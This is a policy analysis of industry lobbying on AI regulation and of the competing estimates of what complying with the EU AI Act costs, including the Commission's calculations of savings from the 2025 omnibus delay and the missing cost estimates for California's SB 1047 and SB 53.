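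About half of the business comments cited the commenter's own work, but the difference from other groups was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected companies to cite themselves more than others do, because an earlier study had found this in food companies' submissions on public health. Only 38 commenters accounted for 55 per cent of self-citation, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses.

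Of the research works that universities cited, 40 per cent came from the commenter's own institution, compared with 16 per cent for businesses. These figures don't fit the discussion section, where Tran and colleagues write that business commenters most often refer to their own research. Companies did stand out for citing preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, which made up 64 per cent of their citations to their own research. The comparison between universities and businesses may be somewhat unfair to universities, because databases record authors' employers more completely for research articles than for web pages.

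### What a citation count can measure

A citation shows that a commenter pointed to a source. The source may be wrong, irrelevant or misdescribed. The researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources, which they acknowledge is the study's main limitation.

Counting citations can even be misleading for claims about cost. Suppose a company tells an agency that it spent $400,000 and four months testing a model to comply with an earlier rule, and cites nothing because the figures come from its own accounts. A campaign group sends a comment of the same length with links to ten news stories about harmful chatbots. The campaign group has more citations, but only the company has provided evidence of what a rule costs. An official would still need to see the accounts, since the company has a reason to exaggerate.

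Tran and colleagues go further than their data allow when they call civil society groups "honest brokers" and businesses "issue advocates". The terms come from the political scientist Roger Pielke, who used "honest broker" for an expert who widens the choices open to policymakers and "issue advocate" for one who argues for a particular choice. A group that cites research, laws and news articles may be using all of them to argue for one policy. The researchers concede that they did not record which policies commenters supported.

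Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies gain control over regulators by burying them in technical material. Public comments alone do not appear to work that way, since companies in this sample cited less than most other organisations. The researchers also suspect that companies' calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic, because the companies cite so little evidence themselves. This suspicion is less well supported, because the lack of citations makes the calls look inconsistent but does not show why companies make them.

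The federal dockets also differ from the disputes over SB 1047 and the AI Act because an agency is legally required to consider comments, which gives commenters a reason to build a formal record. A letter to a senator or a commissioner may be meant mainly for newspapers. We therefore can't use the ratios to judge how well either side argued in Sacramento or Brussels.

### What organisations told the Commission in 2020

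An earlier study did use submissions about the AI Act, written before the law was drafted. In 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on regulating AI and asked the public to answer a questionnaire. In *AI Regulation in the European Union*, Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023) analysed 505 of the 1,216 responses, leaving out private citizens, organisations outside the EU and anonymous respondents. They averaged the answers to six questions about the dangers of AI and six about mandatory requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping. Respondents rated each item from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important").

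| Respondent | Responses in the sample | Concern about AI | Support for mandatory requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 201 | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 85 | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 109 | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 110 | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted laxer rules, but on average they still rated mandatory requirements as important. Technology companies scored 4.06 on the requirements and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

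These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Companies gave them a year before the Commission proposed the Act, when nobody knew what any particular requirement would involve. A manufacturer could sincerely rate human oversight as important in 2020 and three years later object to the detailed duties, as many executives did in their open letter. The questionnaire also came before the debate over general-purpose models.

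Tallberg and colleagues treat innovation versus protection as the main line of conflict over AI regulation. They acknowledge that this is an assumption based on how politicians and companies talk, and that the real relationship may be more complicated than a trade-off. The questions they analysed did not require respondents to choose between the two. A company might have given a low score because it feared for innovation, or because it thought a requirement would not make anyone safer. The study therefore shows that businesses and other groups disagreed about how strict the rules should be, but it is not evidence that stricter rules reduce innovation.

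### Influence outside written submissions

Much lobbying leaves no public document to count. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts in January and February 2024 about how industry influences American rules on general-purpose AI. They included congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks, but nobody then working for a company that developed such models.

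In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting, or influencing what policymakers discuss and how they see it. Direct advocacy came up in 13 and influence through academia in 10. Only one interviewee mentioned overloading officials with information, which is consistent with the low citation counts in companies' comments. Nine described companies withholding what they know or releasing only favourable examples. This matters for claims about cost because companies have the best records of their compliance costs and can choose which figures to publish.

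Two of the experts interviewed, one at an American advocacy group and one at a European think tank, said that companies present safety and innovation as opposites. Others said companies appeal to a race with China. These accounts confirm that companies use such arguments in private as well as in open letters, but they aren't evidence of whether the arguments are correct. The researchers had shown each expert a list of possible methods of influence, which probably affected what the experts mentioned. The counts measure how many experts thought a method was important, not how often it works.

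Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured American AI policy, in the sense of bending it against the public interest. They worried more about weak rules than about large companies using strict rules to keep out competitors, a possibility only three discussed. One interviewee, an economist, said that regulatory barriers hardly matter to market entry when a single training run costs billions of dollars. The economist was not speaking about SB 1047, but the point is a reason to doubt the prediction that the bill would entrench the largest developers.

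Birhane, Angius and colleagues hand-coded 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* and found the claim that regulation stifles innovation in 16, more than any other argument of its kind. The claim appeared in 24 per cent of the 25 articles they selected from a collection made by researchers studying industry influence, and in 13 per cent of the 75 they sampled from Reuters. Coding such material requires a lot of judgment. Two readers coded each article for methods of influence, and they agreed completely on only 21 before discussing their answers. The researchers classed the innovation claim as a justification for industry influence without checking whether it was true, so their count measures only how often it appears.

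### The omnibus and the lobbying papers

The Commission's plan to delay and simplify the AI Act prompted two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, to try to trace industry influence more directly. Their report, *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026), compares eight proposed changes to EU digital law with passages from industry papers. Three of the changes concern the AI Act.

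Some of the Commission's proposals closely match what lobbyists requested. Dot Europe, a lobby group whose members include large technology companies, had asked for exactly the exemption from registration that the Commission proposed. The Act allows the use of sensitive personal data to correct bias in high-risk AI systems. Google wanted this permission to cover all AI systems, and the Commission proposed a similar extension.

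The match on the delay is looser. The trade associations CCIA Europe and DigitalEurope had asked for at least twelve months between the publication of standards or similar aids and the start of the rules. The Commission proposed twelve months only for regulated products. For Annex III uses it proposed six, the minimum requested by the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small companies. By the same method, someone comparing the proposal with the Alliance's letter could conclude that small companies had written this part. Meta had wanted the whole Act paused, but the Commission refused.

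In *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026), The Good Lobby, another advocacy group, counts seven of the eight changes as closely aligned with the positions of large technology companies. But Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl set no rule for how similar two texts must be to count as a match, and did not systematically compare the proposals with what governments, small companies or consumer groups wanted. They also studied the Commission's proposal rather than the law that legislators adopted.

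Even a perfect match would not prove influence. Tran and colleagues cite the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's point that a rule can match a group's preferences without the group having captured the regulator. Here, the late standards gave the Commission a reason to postpone the high-risk rules whether or not technology companies asked for a delay. Whether lobbying influenced the changes is also a separate question from whether they were well founded. The Delors Centre's *The EU’s Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the package for relying on "one-sided cost savings estimates", which would be a fault even if no lobbyist had asked for the package.

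Researchers can better gauge commenters' influence by comparing a rule before and after people comment on it. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) did this for federal rules on all subjects, using a collection of 42.3 million comments. Agencies adopted wording from 10.8 per cent of the comments linked to provisions they modified and 26 per cent of those linked to provisions they added. A language model made these judgments, and human checkers agreed with it in 80 per cent of 70 test cases. The percentages leave out provisions that agencies kept unchanged, so they overstate how often commenters get their way. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to Tran and colleagues.

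Shared wording could still have come from somewhere else, such as a suggestion an official heard elsewhere. But the before-and-after comparison rules out wording the agency had already written when the comments arrived. A similar test of the omnibus would need the Commission's internal drafts from before and after it received the lobbying papers.

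## Estimates of what compliance costs

Several organisations have estimated the cost of complying with the AI Act, at figures ranging from about €200 million to more than €6 billion a year. Almost all of these estimates derive from one study published in 2021, but they use different assumptions about how many AI systems the Act would cover and how much of the work companies would have done anyway. There appears to be no published estimate of what developers would spend to comply with SB 1047 or SB 53.

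### How the 2021 study worked

Economists estimate the cost of a rule by multiplying the number of systems it covers by the cost of compliance for each, then subtracting what companies would have spent anyway. The European Commission paid for such an estimate before it proposed the AI Act in April 2021. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, produced it with two consultancies, ICF and Wavestone.

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Renda, Arroyo and colleagues estimated the cost of meeting five requirements for an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. They listed the necessary tasks, such as checking data and holding meetings, and estimated the time for each with a method developed by Germany's statistics office. The work came to 343 hours, or €10,977 at €32 an hour. Outside data, security tests and a fifth of an employee's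 time raised the total to €29,277 a year, about 17 per cent of the development cost.

The Commission then used these figures in its own impact assessment, but counted only some of them.

| Requirement | Cost per system in the study | Treatment in the Commission's impact assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | €2,763 | Counted, less about a third |
| Documentation and record-keeping | €4,390 | Counted, less about a third |
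| Information for users | €3,627 | Counted, less about a third |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out, as a cost to the system's user |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, as normal business practice |
| Total | €29,277 | €6,000 to €7,000 |

Renda and colleagues estimated the number of systems by dividing the EU's forecast AI market for 2025, €66.3 billion, by €170,000, which gives about 390,000. They assumed that 10 per cent would be high-risk, which leaves 39,000 systems and a cost of €1.14 billion. They then deducted 36 per cent for work that companies would do anyway, which left €726 million for 2025. A lower market forecast gave €347 million. Conformity assessments, the formal checks before sale, would add another €727 million under the higher forecast, for a total of about €1.45 billion.

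Dividing market size by the cost of developing one system is a weak step, because it treats sales as development spending. If a system costs €170,000 to develop and brings in €1.7 million, this method counts it as ten systems. Intellera's *An analysis of the cost of compliance with the AI Act* (2022), which concerns small and medium-sized firms, includes a scenario based on research and development spending instead.

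The 36 per cent deduction is also uncertain. Renda and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, how much of the required work companies already did. They ranked industries by how intensively each used data, then assumed that even the best prepared could save no more than half the cost and that the others would partly or wholly catch up by 2025. They also acknowledged that nobody knew the true share of high-risk systems.

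Other choices made the estimate too low. Most experts at a workshop for the study thought €32 an hour was less than AI specialists earn, and doubling that rate would raise the cost per system to about €40,000. The researchers left out outside legal advice and didn't estimate the sales a company loses while it waits for certification. They also based the study on requirements proposed in 2020, so it doesn't cover the duties on general-purpose models that legislators added later. So none of the European figures below is an estimate of what the Act costs a frontier developer.

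### The Commission's lower figure

In its 2021 impact assessment, the European Commission reasoned that a company has to make sure its product works even if no law requires it. It therefore removed the cost of robustness and accuracy for companies following standard practice. It cut the remaining supplier costs by about a third and estimated €6,000 to €7,000 per system, which it called 4 to 5 per cent of the development cost, though the exact range is 3.5 to 4.1 per cent. Applying the Commission's rate to €65 billion of investment gives about €3 billion if every AI system is covered. The Commission expected the Act to cover 5 to 15 per cent of systems, so its estimate for 2025 was €100 million to €500 million.

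It added about €100 million for verification. An outside body would charge €3,000 to €7,500 to review one product's documents, but only some high-risk systems would need this review. Most of the others, including recruitment software, could go on sale after the provider's own checks.

The Commission called these figures maximums, although they leave out several costs. One is human oversight, which would cost users about €300 million a year if each of the study's 39,000 high-risk systems needed €7,764 of it. The Commission may also have deducted some existing work twice. The study deducted about a third to cover everything companies already did, including work on robustness, but the Commission removed robustness altogether and then applied a similar deduction.

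The Commission's estimate also compares the Act with a Europe that had no AI laws, which leaves out the separate national laws the Commission expected if there were no Act. If complying with those laws would have cost companies anything, the Act's extra cost is lower than the estimate.

### The €31 billion figure

In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the American think tank ITIF, published a much larger estimate. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* cited the Commission's impact assessment as its starting point. It projected that costs would reach €10.9 billion a year by 2025 and that AI investment would fall by almost 20 per cent.

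The total can be reconstructed from the study's higher market forecast, in which EU spending on AI from 2021 to 2025 adds up to €182 billion. 17.2 per cent of that is €31.3 billion. Renda and colleagues had published the yearly amounts in a table, calculated as if the rules covered every AI system and companies did none of the required work already. They used the table as an intermediate step towards their estimate for high-risk systems.

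CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) objected to both assumptions. The main duties apply only to high-risk systems, which the study assumed were 10 per cent of the total. The 17 per cent rate applies only to a company that does not already meet any of the requirements. CEPS also pointed out that Mueller had cited the supporting study as if it were the Commission's impact assessment. The table below uses the study's yearly figures to show how much each assumption matters.

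| Share of AI systems covered | Existing practice deducted? | Cost to the EU, 2021 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | No | €31.3 billion |
| 100 per cent | Yes | €24.2 billion |
| 35 per cent | No | €11.0 billion |
| 10 per cent | No | €3.1 billion |
| 10 per cent | Yes | €2.4 billion |

The 35 per cent row comes from Mueller's defence. Mueller told Tech Monitor that up to 35 per cent of the European economy was in sectors the Act called high-risk, and that the Commission had chosen 10 per cent "arbitrarily". The criticism of the 10 per cent figure is fair, since neither the Commission nor CEPS had counted high-risk systems. But the 35 per cent includes whole sectors, and the Act covers only particular uses within them. In education, for example, CEPS explained that the Act covers systems that assess students or decide who gets a place, which excludes a program that draws up timetables.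 Even if every system in those sectors were high-risk, the cost would be €11 billion, about a third of Mueller's total.

Mueller also warned that regulators could lengthen the list of high-risk uses and that the Act's definitions were vague. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) argued in *More Than Meets The AI* that the draft's definition of AI was broad enough to include much ordinary software. A forecast of the AI market could therefore understate the number of covered systems. This is a good reason to test a share above 10 per cent, but it does not justify applying the full cost to every AI system.

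Mueller asked why a law was needed if companies already did the work. A Commission official replied that protecting rights and safety could not depend on companies' goodwill. Both arguments are compatible with deducting part of the estimated cost to account for existing practice. If seven out of ten vendors already test their software for bias, a rule requiring such tests adds a cost for the other three and protects people from their untested software.

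The prediction that investment would fall by almost 20 per cent also does not follow from the 17 per cent cost rate, because higher costs do not necessarily reduce investment. If companies kept their AI budgets fixed and each system cost 17 per cent more, they would spend the same amount but build about 15 per cent fewer systems. If only a tenth of systems cost more, the number built would fall by about 1.5 per cent. Investment could fall if projects became unprofitable, but estimating that would require evidence on profit margins.

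Events have also overtaken the forecast, since the high-risk duties did not apply at any time between 2021 and 2025.

### The €400,000 figure for small firms

Mueller also wrote that a small business could pay up to €400,000 in compliance costs for one high-risk product. This figure is better supported than the €31 billion, though Mueller applied it to the wrong size of company.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system, a set of internal procedures for keeping products up to standard. Koen Cobbaert, a health-software specialist at Philips, estimated the cost for the study, using a medical device company with 100 employees and no such system. Setting one up and getting one product through assessment would cost €193,000 to €330,050, plus €71,400 a year for upkeep. Six of the 11 people who answered a survey at the study's workshop considered these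 the most realistic estimates.

CEPS complained that Mueller had probably just added €330,000 and €71,400, but Renda and colleagues had done the same, giving a first-year total of €264,400 to €401,450 for this company. A Commission official made a better objection, telling Tech Monitor that the estimate was for 100 employees, while Mueller had applied it to firms with up to 50. The study's estimate for a firm of 50 is €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if the firm has a quality management system that only needs upgrading.

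Many small firms would also avoid some of these costs. About €114,000 of the €401,450 pays for outside audits and reviews, which a vendor of recruitment software would not need because it can assess its own product. That leaves about €287,000 for a vendor with 100 employees. But none of these totals includes the €29,277 for meeting the five requirements themselves.

According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'*, the Commission's staff said that including the cost of quality management systems would be "misleading" because most companies making AI systems already had them. That is plausible for makers of medical devices, because product safety law already expects such a system, but much less plausible for a start-up that sells hiring software. Mueller replied that if established companies already had these systems, the Act would favour them over newcomers. For some Annex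 III uses, Mueller's argument is stronger than the Commission's. The Commission compared compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 with the €174,000 in value that an average small firm adds in a year. It would have reached a different conclusion about a firm that also had to set up a quality management system.

Mueller added that the cost would take about 40 per cent of the profits of a business with a turnover of €10 million, which implies profits of about €1 million. Most of the cost falls in the first year. If the firm then paid €71,400 a year for upkeep, it would spend about 7 per cent of the same profits.

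DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026) puts the cost for a small or medium-sized firm at up to €319,000 initially and up to €150,000 a year afterwards, and attributes both figures to the Commission's analysis. The initial cost matches the 2021 study's figure for a firm with 50 employees, but the study's yearly cost is €71,400, less than half the statement's figure.

The same statement gives another initial cost of €600,000, based on a 2025 report from the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute. It lists only about half of that, with about €100,000 a year for staff and more than €200,000 for certification. A note on the report in *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* (Bonefeld-Dahl, 2026) lists these two sums alongside an annual operating cost of €300,000. If the €300,000 is a separate item, DIGITALEUROPE has presented a yearly expense as an initial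 one, but if it is the sum of the other two, the €600,000 includes the same money twice.

### DIGITALEUROPE's €3.3 billion and a headline from 2026

DIGITALEUROPE's *The Executive Brief* (2025) puts the annual cost of complying with the AI Act at €3.3 billion, "assuming 10% of AI products are subject to it". The trade association cites the 2021 study in a footnote and gives no calculation of its own. In that study, €3.3 billion is the high estimate of global costs in 2025, assuming that a tenth of all AI systems worldwide, including those never sold in Europe, would have to meet the Act's requirements. The EU figure in the same table is €726 million, less than a quarter as much.

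Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, who heads DIGITALEUROPE, repeated the €3.3 billion figure in *The Parliament Magazine* in March 2026, during the negotiations on the AI omnibus. The headline of her article puts the cost at €31 billion, but the article itself neither mentions that figure nor gives a source for it. It almost certainly comes from Mueller. She also warns that compliance costs could reduce AI investment by 20 per cent and erode up to 40 per cent of a small firm's profits, and both figures match those Mueller published in 2021. An editor may have written the headline, but it repeated a number that CEPS had rebutted in September 2021 and left out the five-year period that the number originally covered.

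The table compares the annual figures. Mueller's five-year average is lower than Mueller's figure for 2025 because the market forecast rises steeply.

| Source | Annual cost | Share of AI systems covered | Deduction for existing practice | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mueller, Center for Data Innovation | €6.2 billion on average; €10.9 billion by 2025 | All | None | EU |
| DIGITALEUROPE | €3.3 billion | 10 per cent | 36 per cent | World, though presented as the cost of the Act |
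| Renda and colleagues | €347 million to €726 million in 2025; up to €1.45 billion with conformity assessment | 10 per cent | 36 per cent | EU |
| European Commission | €100 million to €500 million by 2025, plus about €100 million for verification | 5 to 15 per cent | Robustness removed, the rest cut by about a third | EU |

The estimate by Renda and colleagues is the most useful of these, because they published each step and anyone can change an assumption. For example, if 20 per cent of systems are covered instead of 10, their highest figure for 2025 doubles to about €2.9 billion. Their method is consistent with a total between a few hundred million euros and about €3 billion a year. It would give €31 billion over five years only if nearly every AI system in Europe were high-risk.

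### Projects that companies abandon

A total for compliance costs includes only the companies that comply. Some people interviewed for the study said they might avoid regulated products to save money, which Renda and colleagues noted would lower the total. A small total could therefore mean that a rule is cheap to follow or that it has driven companies away. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021) lists deterred investment, slower digitisation and the emigration of entrepreneurs as costs that its €31 billion estimate leaves out.

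Bonefeld-Dahl describes a manufacturer that abandoned an AI camera project after reviewing the Act's requirements on documentation, testing and monitoring. Animals kept triggering the company's safety barriers at night and stopping production, so it had developed a camera that could tell them from people. Totals of compliance costs don't include this kind of loss. But the article doesn't name the company or give the cost of compliance or of the stoppages, so nobody else can check whether the Act was the deciding factor.

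In another, weaker example, DIGITALEUROPE presents the AI Act and the GDPR as simply contradictory. A consultancy dropped a recruitment tool because the Act required tests for bias, which need data on applicants' ethnicity, while the GDPR required each applicant's explicit consent to use such data. But the Act lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to correct bias under certain conditions, which the consultancy may have found too strict.

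Lawmakers may also want rules to stop some projects. The European Commission gave the example of recruitment software that is profitable only if its provider doesn't have to stop it from discriminating against women. A rule that keeps such a product off the market has worked, even though the provider loses sales.

### Official hours and language models in the United States

American agencies usually estimate how many hours of paperwork a rule will cause. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* (Rinehart, 2025), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compared three official estimates with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Rinehart asked each model to act as a company's compliance officer and estimate how many hours the company would need to comply.

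Two of the rules are part of California's consumer privacy law and apply to tens of thousands of businesses. The federal Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the third under President Biden's executive order on AI. It would have required developers of the most advanced models and owners of very large computing clusters to report to the government every quarter.

| Rule | Official hours per company, first year | ChatGPT | Claude and Grok |
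|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy risk assessments | 120 | 90 to 250 | 400 to 580 |
| California rules on automated decisions | 240 to 360 | 80 to 300 | 450 to 730 |
| Federal reporting by frontier developers | 333 | 280 | 1,140 (Claude); 380 (Grok) |

Rinehart concluded that officials systematically underestimate costs. The table only partly supports this, since ChatGPT's estimate for the federal rule was below the official one and Grok's was close to it. The models had no company records, and their estimates for the same rule differed by a factor of four. Rinehart calls all the estimates "heroic" and offers the models' answers as a "gut check".

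There is better evidence that official estimates are unreliable, but it shows errors in both directions. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. The office examined 200 such estimates and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

Rinehart's ten-year totals for the Californian rules are unusable because they are about ten times too high. California's economists put the cost of risk assessments at $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year. That adds up to no more than $765 million over ten years, but Rinehart gives $4 billion to $7 billion. Rinehart's totals for automated decisions are too high by a similar factor.

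The federal rule is the closest of the three to SB 1047 and SB 53. The Bureau expected it to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. Rinehart divided 5,000 by 15 to get 333 hours per company, the lowest figure consistent with the Bureau's estimates. With five companies, each would need 1,000 hours, which is close to Claude's answer.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations told the Bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of Pundi X, a cryptocurrency payments company, suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. At $100.61 an hour, the wage California's economists used for lawyers, 333 hours cost about $34,000 and 1,140 hours about $115,000. Even the top of the Pundi X range is less than 1 per cent of the $100 million that a developer had to spend on one model before SB 1047 applied. But the federal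 rule required only reports and answers to follow-up questions, whereas SB 1047 also required safeguards, a shutdown capability and an annual audit.

### The missing estimate for California's frontier bills

A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 1047's requirements "not onerous", partly because they reached only models costing over $100 million to train. That threshold suggests developers could afford to comply, but it doesn't show what compliance would cost. Encina Advisors (2024) argued in an economic analysis of the bill, hosted on CalChamber's website, that developers might find it attractive to move to other states, where AI clusters already existed and moving would cost less than going overseas. The price of an audit or a safety protocol would be only one factor in a decision to move.

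California's legislature also examines what bills cost, but it looks at the state's budget. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, the legislator Anna Caballero explained that the Appropriations Committee considers "what is it going to cost the state to implement" a bill. The first item in the legislature's fiscal analysis of SB 53 is a cost to the state's Department of Justice, probably in the low millions of dollars a year. A state agency's costs are a poor guide to a developer's, since a company may spend months preparing a report that an official can read in an afternoon.

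Developers' costs would have been easier to estimate than the European ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its own frontier rule to cover at most 15 companies, so a researcher could have asked each likely developer what it already spent on testing and security, then gotten quotes from auditors for the remaining costs. Developers would have had a reason to exaggerate, but legislators could have compared their answers with one another and with the safety work several developers had already promised.

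## How the Commission calculated the savings from delay

The Commission reused the 2021 cost figures in November 2025, when it had to show how much the AI omnibus would save. Instead of an impact assessment, it published an analysis by its officials, the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which estimated that the proposed changes to the AI Act would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. Postponing the high-risk rules, the change companies had campaigned for, accounts for less than half of those savings, even at the highest estimate.

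### The five savings

| Proposed change | Calculation | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|
| End companies' duty to train staff in AI | 1.65 million firms with ten or more employees × 13.5 per cent that use AI × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
| Delay the high-risk rules | 34 per cent of €200 million to €600 million | €68 million to €204 million |
| Move supervision of some AI systems to the AI Office | 62 fewer posts × €60,000 | €3.7 million, for public authorities |
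| Allow simpler documents for "small mid-caps" | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| End registration of systems judged not to be high-risk | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

These figures are for the Commission's proposal, not for the law that legislators adopted in 2026.

The three smallest savings hardly affect the total, but the one for small mid-caps contains a mistake. These are companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized, and the European Commission estimated that there were 38,000 of them. It assumed that 41 per cent of them use AI, that a third of those also develop it, and that the Act's requirements apply to about a tenth of these developers. Those steps give about 520 companies and a saving of about €1 million, but the Commission's figure was 1,250 companies. Leaving out the 41 per cent gives roughly that figure.

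The table also omits a saving that could be larger, from the Commission's plan to let all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality management system. The Act gave that option only to firms with fewer than ten employees. The Commission estimated that the change would help about 7,000 more companies, but gave no amount because it had no reliable cost data. If each company saved €10,000, the total would be €70 million, slightly more than the lowest estimate for the delay. In its public Q&A, *Digital Package*, the Commission added the 7,000 to the 1,250 and attributed all 8,250 to the concessions for small mid-caps.

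### The €1,000 for staff training

The largest saving comes from a change separate from the delay, which replaces companies' duty to train their staff in AI (the Act calls this AI literacy) with a duty on governments to encourage training. Legislators added the companies' duty during the original negotiations, so the Commission's 2021 impact assessment did not cover it.

The Commission had some evidence of what the literacy duty cost from a September 2025 survey of companies in the AI Pact, which have pledged to apply parts of the Act early. It received 44 responses, and the published percentages suggest that 36 companies answered the question about literacy. Thirteen put the extra cost at no more than €10,000 a year, six at €10,000 to €50,000, one at more than €50,000 but probably less than €100,000, and three at more than €100,000. The other 13 apparently gave no figure. The average for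 the 23 that did is about €27,000, using the middle of each band and €100,000 for the top one.

The European Commission used €1,000 per company instead of €27,000. It pointed out that nearly half the companies in the survey had more than 750 employees, that training costs rise with the number of staff, and that many companies would train people without a legal duty. Those are good reasons to choose a much lower figure, but they don't explain why it should be €1,000. The choice has a large effect because the Commission multiplied the figure by 222,750 companies. Using €500 would give a saving of €111 million, while €2,000 would give €446 million, which is more than the Commission's highest estimate for all five changes together.

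### Where the 34 per cent comes from

To calculate the savings from the delay, the Commission started with its 2021 cost estimate of €200 million to €600 million a year, including verification. That estimate assumed that harmonised standards would be available, so the Commission asked the AI Pact companies how much more they expected to pay without them. Of those that answered, 20 per cent expected an increase of more than 80 per cent, 13.33 per cent expected 50 to 80 per cent, and 26.67 per cent expected 20 to 50 per cent. The remaining 40 per cent could not give a figure.

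The Commission concluded that the average increase was 34 per cent but did not show how it got there. The number can be reconstructed by valuing the three bands at 80, 65 and 35 per cent and counting the companies without a figure as zero:

(0.20 × 80) + (0.1333 × 65) + (0.2667 × 35) + (0.40 × 0) = 34

If this is what officials did, they counted companies that answered "we can't say" as having no increase. Leaving those companies out gives an average increase of about 57 per cent, which would raise the saving to between €113 million and €340 million. The Commission's method gave the more cautious figure, and valuing the open-ended top band at 80 per cent also kept the average down.

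The small number of companies behind the estimate is a bigger problem. Respondents chose which sections of the survey to answer, and the European Commission did not report how many answered this question. Its annex on consultations describes the other exercises in detail but has no chapter on the AI Pact survey. The percentages are possible only if 15 or 30 of the 44 companies answered, which means the estimate for the whole EU is based on figures from nine or 18 companies respectively. If only nine gave figures, and one of those in the top band had declined to, the average would have fallen by five percentage points and the highest estimate of the saving by €32 million.

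These companies had volunteered to start early, so they had probably thought about compliance more than most. But most of the Act's rules did not yet apply, so they were predicting costs rather than reporting them. The survey also opened on the same day as the Commission's call for evidence on simplifying digital laws, and a company that hoped for a delay had a reason to choose a high band.

The 2021 baseline may be too low. At a round table in September 2025, a business association told officials that compliance cost about €100,000 per high-risk project, compared with €6,000 to €7,000 per system in the Commission's impact assessment. Using the association's figure in the same calculation would make the delay worth at least seven times as much. The association gave no method and represented companies that would benefit from a high estimate, so officials had good reason not to adopt its figure.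 But they could have shown how much the result depended on the 2021 baseline. Niestadt notes that the Commission acknowledged in 2025 that several costs could be higher than its 2021 estimates.

### A delay that saves money for three years

The Commission presented the delay as saving up to €204 million "per year", although the delay is temporary. This matters most for the total it used to advertise the whole digital package, which also changes the rules on data, cookies and cybersecurity. The Commission wrote in its conclusion that businesses would save at least €5 billion by 2029, but its summary table gives €5 billion as the maximum. In its questions and answers, it called the €5 billion "one-off" savings, though about €4 billion of that is annual savings counted three times.

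The savings add up to €5 billion only if the delay saves its maximum of €204 million in each of three years, or €612 million. But the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules would apply to listed uses by December 2027 and to regulated products by August 2028. In 2029 the rules would apply with or without the omnibus, so companies would pay the same either way, whether or not the standards exist by then. The delay can't save anything that year, and for listed uses it can't save anything in 2028 either. Even if every high-risk system got the full 16 months, the delay could save at most €272 million at the Commission's own rate.

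The saving also depends on the standards being ready before the rules start, which the fixed dates in the adopted law do not guarantee. If companies still have no standards in December 2027, they will pay the additional 34 per cent then.

In another respect, the Commission underestimated the savings. While the high-risk rules are suspended, companies avoid the ordinary cost of complying as well as the extra cost of complying without standards, but the Commission left out the ordinary cost. That was reasonable in a document about simplification, because companies save this money by postponing the protections the Act requires.

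### What companies said they needed

The surveys are good evidence that late standards were causing trouble. They are weaker evidence that companies needed a later date.

A public consultation on the EU's AI strategy in the spring of 2025 drew 230 responses. The European Commission wrote that 77.5 per cent of the companies developing AI named the high-risk timetable, given the late standards and guidance, as their main challenge. Elsewhere in the same chapter, it reported that 62 of these companies named the lack of standards, guidance or other tools. Since 62 is 77.5 per cent of 80, the two figures almost certainly describe the same replies. The companies had therefore said they lacked help with compliance, and the Commission restated this as a problem with the timetable. Uncertainty about the Act's scope and which rules applied was named in 52 replies. Since 62 and 52 add up to more than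 80, a company could evidently choose more than one obstacle.

The Commission similarly used the AI Pact survey as evidence about the timetable, citing the 52.5 per cent of respondents who complained of delays in standardisation. A larger share, 75 per cent, complained of ambiguous requirements and missing guidance. Postponing the rules gives officials time to write guidance but does not clarify the wording of unclear articles.

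Small companies put even less emphasis on standards. The Commission received 106 replies from a panel of mostly small and medium-sized businesses, more than 70 per cent of them from Greece, Poland and Spain. Asked about difficulties with the AI Act, 30 per cent named uncertainty about its scope and which rules applied, and 18 per cent named access to standards, guidance or other tools. Another 13 per cent did not know which authority would supervise them, 12 per cent lacked resources, and 8 per cent cited bureaucracy or duplication. When asked what would help most, a third chose templates and toolkits, 27 per cent a contact point for free advice, and 23 per cent staff training, all of which the Commission could provide without changing the law.

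A few panel members estimated their total cost of complying with the Act, at between €150 and €50,000. They named staff, legal advice and technical changes among the largest expenses and considered certification a smaller one. The range is weak evidence of what a typical provider of high-risk systems would pay, because there were so few estimates and no information about what each company sold.

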